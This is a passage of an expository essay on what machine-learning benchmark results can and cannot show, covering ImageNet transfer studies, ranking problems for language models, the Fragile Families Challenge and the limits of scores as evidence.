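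In the simulation, a small supply of new benchmarks greatly reduced concentration, while a stronger dislike of overused ones made little difference. The concentration index reportedly fell below 0.2 once the chance of a new benchmark reached about one in 10,000 per step. That threshold is doubtful, because an index below 0.2 requires at least six benchmarks in use, and each run had only 10,000 steps, enough to add about one benchmark at that rate. Having too many benchmarks can also harm a field, as the satellite-image models show.

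Prizes for new ideas could address the problem Bourlard described by supporting a method while its error rate is still high. But someone would have to decide which ideas are promising, and benchmarks became popular partly because people distrusted such decisions. An organiser could rely less on these decisions by also asking for something measurable, such as good results from very little data.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, proposes changing how reviewers judge papers. Authors would state an idea about how models work, say what behaviour it predicts, and design an experiment to test for it. His hypothetical example is the idea that language models stick more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer. A researcher could test this without a record score or a large computer, by giving several models prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and measuring how similar the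 output is to the prompt. If the similarity did not rise with prompt length, the idea would be wrong. An older kind of network, to which the idea should not apply, would serve as a control.

One objection is that authors could unconsciously design an experiment to confirm their idea, whereas a benchmark score is harder to manipulate. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that clear predictions and controls can make such experiments just as rigorous. That seems right if authors commit to the prediction before they see the results, but a reviewer who sees only the finished paper can't easily tell whether they did.

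Reviewers would also have to do more under the proposal, and they are already struggling. Lu and colleagues found that reviewers' confidence in their own judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Changes to reviewing can also have unintended effects. Several conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. In a simulation by Lu and colleagues, this requirement gave the most prolific authors more control over which papers were accepted, and the range of accepted topics narrowed. They present the simulation as an illustration, not a forecast.

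Diaz-Rodriguez points to three well-known lines of research that already follow his approach, so it can produce good work. But these examples don't show that reviewers using his rules would choose better papers. A conference could test this by giving his instructions to a random half of its reviewers and checking years later which half had accepted more papers that other researchers built on.

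## What a benchmark result can and cannot show

The network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2015 had an error rate of 3.6%. This figure describes one model's answers on one set of photographs. The score alone does not support the much larger conclusions people wanted to draw from it, for example that the model would do as well on other photographs, that computers were getting better at recognising images in general, or that a company could rely on the model in a product.

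### From a score to a decision

Psychologists have a similar problem with intelligence tests, where they have to justify the step from a person's answers to a claim about intelligence. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt their solution to benchmarks. In this approach, validity is a property of a conclusion and not of a test, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. They describe five steps that a researcher may want to take, each of which needs its own conditions:

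| Step | Conclusion | What also has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model will have about the same error, or the same rank, on new data of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, randomly drawn and plentiful |
| Extrapolation | It will also do so on other relevant benchmarks | Results hold up on related problems and other kinds of data, and scores on one metric are informative about scores on others |
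| Conceptualisation | It will also do so on the task as people ordinarily understand it | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, the data represent its categories, and the metric reflects what it means to do the task well |
| Predictability | No method could do much better | The methods are varied enough, the dataset is large enough, and it includes the relevant information |
| Decision | People should act on the scores in a certain way | The rule for acting on them reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful side effects |

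Few conclusions need all five conditions to hold. A company choosing a model for one narrow job, for example, doesn't need to know whether a better method is possible. But a single failed condition can invalidate a conclusion that depends on it, so Freiesleben and Zezulka advise researchers to look for the weakest one. If the evidence for it is poor, they should narrow the conclusion, for example from a claim about a model's accuracy to a claim about its rank.

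### Accuracy and rank on other photographs

ImageNet accuracy fails at the extrapolation step. Even on the test set that Recht and colleagues re-created from the same website, accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, although the ranking largely held. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried a dataset that was as different from ImageNet as they could make it while keeping roughly the same size:

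1. They took nouns from WordNet, the database that had supplied ImageNet's categories, and threw out every noun that ImageNet used.
2. They searched LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion captioned pictures from the web, for captions that matched the definitions of the remaining nouns. A language model did the matching without looking at the pictures.
3. They kept the 1,000 nouns with the best matches and 1,000 pictures for each. Nobody checked the labels.

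The resulting dataset looks very different from ImageNet. A neural network identified which of the two a picture came from with 97% accuracy.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s. They knew the ImageNet ranking and might unconsciously have kept tuning until the same ranking appeared. To prevent this, they fixed the number of tuning runs per design in advance. They widened the range of settings only if a design failed to train at all, and then they widened it for every design.

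All nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, ranging from about 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%, but the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. If researchers had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot, they would probably have favored the same designs.

The nine designs were milestones, though, and several were far apart in accuracy, so rankings of closer rivals may not carry over as well. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 randomly chosen designs on several image datasets and found that a design that did well on ImageNet was not necessarily a good choice for the others.

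Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested 19 networks on images that people had collected for a practical purpose. All the networks had first trained on ImageNet, and the researchers then tuned each one carefully for the new task. Among networks with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a further improvement there brought little benefit on most of the tasks:

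| Task | Average gain for each 10 points gained on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in human cells | 2.9 points |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photos | 1.1 points |
| Detecting skin cancer | 0.5 points |
| Detecting disease in cassava leaves | 0.2 points |
| Grading eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 points |
| Classifying land in satellite images | 0.0 points |

The networks still had room to improve on the eye scans, so the lack of gain there was not because they had already reached the best possible score. The winner of a Kaggle contest on these scans scored 0.936 on the contest's metric, while Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the larger ResNet-152 scored 0.890. Training on more varied versions of the same scans, with altered colours and angles, added about 0.03.

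Earlier research had found that ImageNet rankings carried over almost perfectly to twelve other datasets. Fang and colleagues found that all twelve consisted of pictures from the web, as ImageNet does. ImageNot also consists of web pictures. The rankings therefore seem to hold well across collections of web pictures, but much less well for images that doctors or scientists take for their own work. Freiesleben and Zezulka's conclusion that models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image benchmarks is fair for large improvements such as AlexNet's, but too broad for the small ones that separate recent models.

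### Recognising images in general

The conceptualisation step is to judge whether ImageNet is a good stand-in for image recognition as people ordinarily understand it. Its photographs are more typical of their categories than what is found in the world, because people looked at each picture before accepting it. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt built a similar dataset by choosing pictures from their captions alone, which let in more unusual ones. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on this dataset.

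The photographs also come mostly from rich countries. About 45% of those with a known location were from the United States, and about 1% each were from China and India. Searching for "wedding" or "spice" in Hindi would have returned very different pictures.

ImageNet's single label per image is another weakness, since about a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer et al., 2020), a relabelling study, found that each extra point of official accuracy came with 0.86 points of accuracy on the corrected labels for the weaker half of the models, but the relationship was looser for the stronger half. ImageNet results are therefore good evidence of progress at recognising typical web photographs, and weaker evidence about anything else.

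### Why language models are harder to rank

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls model rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Models' accuracy changes when the data change, but their ranking has often stayed the same. He expects rankings to be less stable for large language models.

The first is that some language models get more practice for a test than others, whereas everyone in the ImageNet contest had the same training images. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that, at equal computing power, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The newer models had no such lead on ARC and HellaSwag, which scored a model by which answer it assigned the highest probability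 as a continuation of the question. But when the researchers rewrote those questions in MMLU's format, with all the options listed, the newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. The questions required the same knowledge as before, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple-choice exams.

Hardt's second reason is that language models can attempt almost any task, so organisers combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can then change the order at the top. His third reason is that people are running out of ways to check the answers of models that are better than they are. Researchers can use one model to judge another, but such judges favour their own answers. When the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction for this bias helps no more than doubling the number of answers checked against the truth would.

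Giving every model the same extra training before the test solves part of the first problem. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall's tau between pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

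These models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a model 200 times the size of another will usually score higher on any benchmark. So the result is weaker evidence about rankings of the largest models, which are much closer in ability.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Freiesleben and Zezulka's other example is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which every entry did badly. The challenge used data from a study that had followed more than 4,200 families in large American cities since the birth of a child around 2000. Teams received data on each family up to the child's ninth birthday and had to predict six outcomes at age 15. The organisers scored the predictions against outcome data they had not yet published.

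Teams sent in 160 submissions, and the metric compared their errors with those from predicting the training average $\bar{y}$ for everyone:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}.$$

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used a metric on which a perfect prediction scores 1 and predicting the average scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-off. Because the metric squares the errors, these scores overstate how much smaller the errors were. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error in a child's grades was only about 10% smaller than it would have been from predicting the average. They also report that the best entries were only slightly better than a simple baseline.

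It is tempting to conclude that nobody can predict how a child's life will turn out. To see what else could explain the low scores, it helps to split the error in two, as Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, do:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big].$$

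Here $X$ is everything recorded about a child in the data and $Y$ is the child's average grade. If two children have identical records but averages of 2 and 4, the best possible prediction for both is 3, which gives a squared error of 1. This is irreducible error, and no method can remove it without new information. A model that predicts 3.5 for both has a squared error of 1.25 on average. The additional 0.25 is learning error, which a better method or more training data could remove.

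Poor methods probably don't explain the low scores. The teams used a wide range of techniques, and Salganik and colleagues found that the size of an error depended strongly on which family was being predicted and only weakly on the technique.

Too little data is a much more plausible explanation. Teams had only 2,121 children with known grades to learn from, and 12,942 pieces of information about each. If each piece were a yes-or-no answer, there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A method can learn from so few examples only by assuming the patterns are simple, so it will miss complicated ones. The organisers could check this explanation by training the best methods on larger and larger shares of the families. If the scores were still rising at the full 2,121, more families would probably help.

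The data may also have lacked important information. To find out what was missing, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far from what the best model had predicted. The main interviewer for each family didn't know the predicted or actual grades. On a scale from 1 to 4, these were three of the cases:

| Child | Predicted average | Actual average | What the data did not capture |
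|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took online classes in the basement that term and often played video games there |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents later took her and her mother in |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her mother sometimes threw her out, but the worst answer the survey offered was that they were "not very close" |

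A longer survey could have asked about Lola's neighbour and given Hennessey a better choice of answers. No survey at age nine could have recorded Charles's semester in the basement. But his grades recovered once his mother moved him back upstairs, so an average over several years would have been easier to predict than one term's grades. Bella's outcome was the clearest example of real unpredictability. Her father died unexpectedly after the last survey, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school.

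The interviews show that these explanations are possible, but not how much each contributed. People can nearly always find a reason for a surprising outcome afterwards. A helpful neighbour may have helped Lola a great deal, even if knowing about neighbours is of little use for predicting other children's grades. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of missing questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

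The result also depends on which people and outcomes were studied. The study concentrated on poor families, whose lives are less settled than most, and 15 is a volatile age. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite research on people in their forties in which predictions of hourly wages reached 0.53 on the same metric, although total income and employment remained hard to predict. They conclude that predictions from the usual kinds of data will probably be poor for most life outcomes, especially for young people in poor families. The contest supports that conclusion well, but it doesn't show that life outcomes are unpredictable in principle.

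### Can any dataset measure general ability?

In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its language model had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no benchmark can support a claim of progress toward general AI. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They think adding more tasks would not fix a general benchmark, just as adding more rooms would not fix the museum.

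They point out that researchers choose the tasks haphazardly. The creators of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, asked colleagues for suggestions and received 30. They dropped some because of licensing problems or awkward file formats, or because existing models already did too well on them. The final tasks were all in English and hardly tested negation or the way context changes what a sentence means. The creators made little use of any theory of what it takes to understand language. By contrast, DARPA's original contests tested particular jobs, such as transcribing speech, so people could check whether the test resembled the job.

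Every test is a sample, but nobody can draw a representative sample of the tasks that general ability covers, because there is no complete list of them. A driving test can be representative even though it covers only a few streets, because the examiner knows roughly what driving involves and can pick streets accordingly.

Freiesleben and Zezulka reply more practically that people use language models for thousands of purposes and testing each one separately is impossible, so they need broader tests that are informative about many uses at once. Such a test would require a theory of the ability it measures and test items that follow from that theory. They admit that this is hard, since psychologists have struggled with it for decades even for people, and they advise against simply giving human tests to language models.

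Some evidence also suggests that broad tests measure something real. After equal practice, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in Zhang and colleagues' table of scores, so a model that did well on most of the 24 benchmarks would probably do well on a similar 25th. However, most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and the factor closely followed the amount of computing power used to train each model. The factor may not extend to tasks unlike exams.

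Raji and colleagues are right that a high score on eight language tasks was not evidence of general AI. Broad benchmarks are still useful, because a buyer who knows a model's scores on 24 varied tests can make a better guess about how it will do on a new task than a buyer without those scores. Raji and colleagues recommend supplementing benchmarks with methods such as studying a model's errors, writing test items for specific weaknesses, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

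### Causes, proofs and usefulness

A model can predict well without revealing why something happens. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by British people born in 1958 to predict how far they went in school, and warned that successful prediction does not explain the link. Even if children who used long words stayed in school longer, teaching other children long words might not extend their schooling, because the vocabulary and the schooling could both have come from growing up with educated parents. To find out, a researcher would have to change children's vocabulary and see whether their schooling changed, whereas a hidden test set only measures how accurate the predictions are.

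Even a perfect score does not prove that a program makes no mistakes. If a program gets all $n$ independent test items right, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at the 95% confidence level). For 10,000 items that is 0.03%, or 300 mistakes a day for a program that people use a million times a day. This limit applies only to inputs of the same kind as the test items. Even an enormous number of successes can mislead in mathematics too. In 1919 George Pólya proposed a rule about prime factors that holds for every whole number from 2 to 906,150,256 but fails for 906,150,257.

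A model's usefulness depends on how harmful its mistakes are, not just how many it makes. Suppose two models classify 1,000 mushrooms, 100 of which are poisonous. The first labels 30 poisonous mushrooms edible, and the second labels 80 edible mushrooms poisonous. Neither makes any other mistakes. The first is more accurate, 97% against 92%, but only the second is safe to use. The work needed to put a model into use also matters, and the test doesn't measure it. Netflix decided that its prize-winning system was not worth the engineering work.

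A model with a low score can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that 21% of the families in the Fragile Families training data experienced a lay-off. Suppose that half the families had an 11% risk and the other half a 31% risk, and a model knew every family's risk exactly. Its $R^2$ would be only 0.06, because it couldn't tell which of the high-risk families would experience one. But an agency with enough money to help half the families could use this model to reach about three-quarters of those who would face a lay-off. It would first need to check that the model works equally well for different groups and that the help does more good than harm, neither of which the contest scores show.
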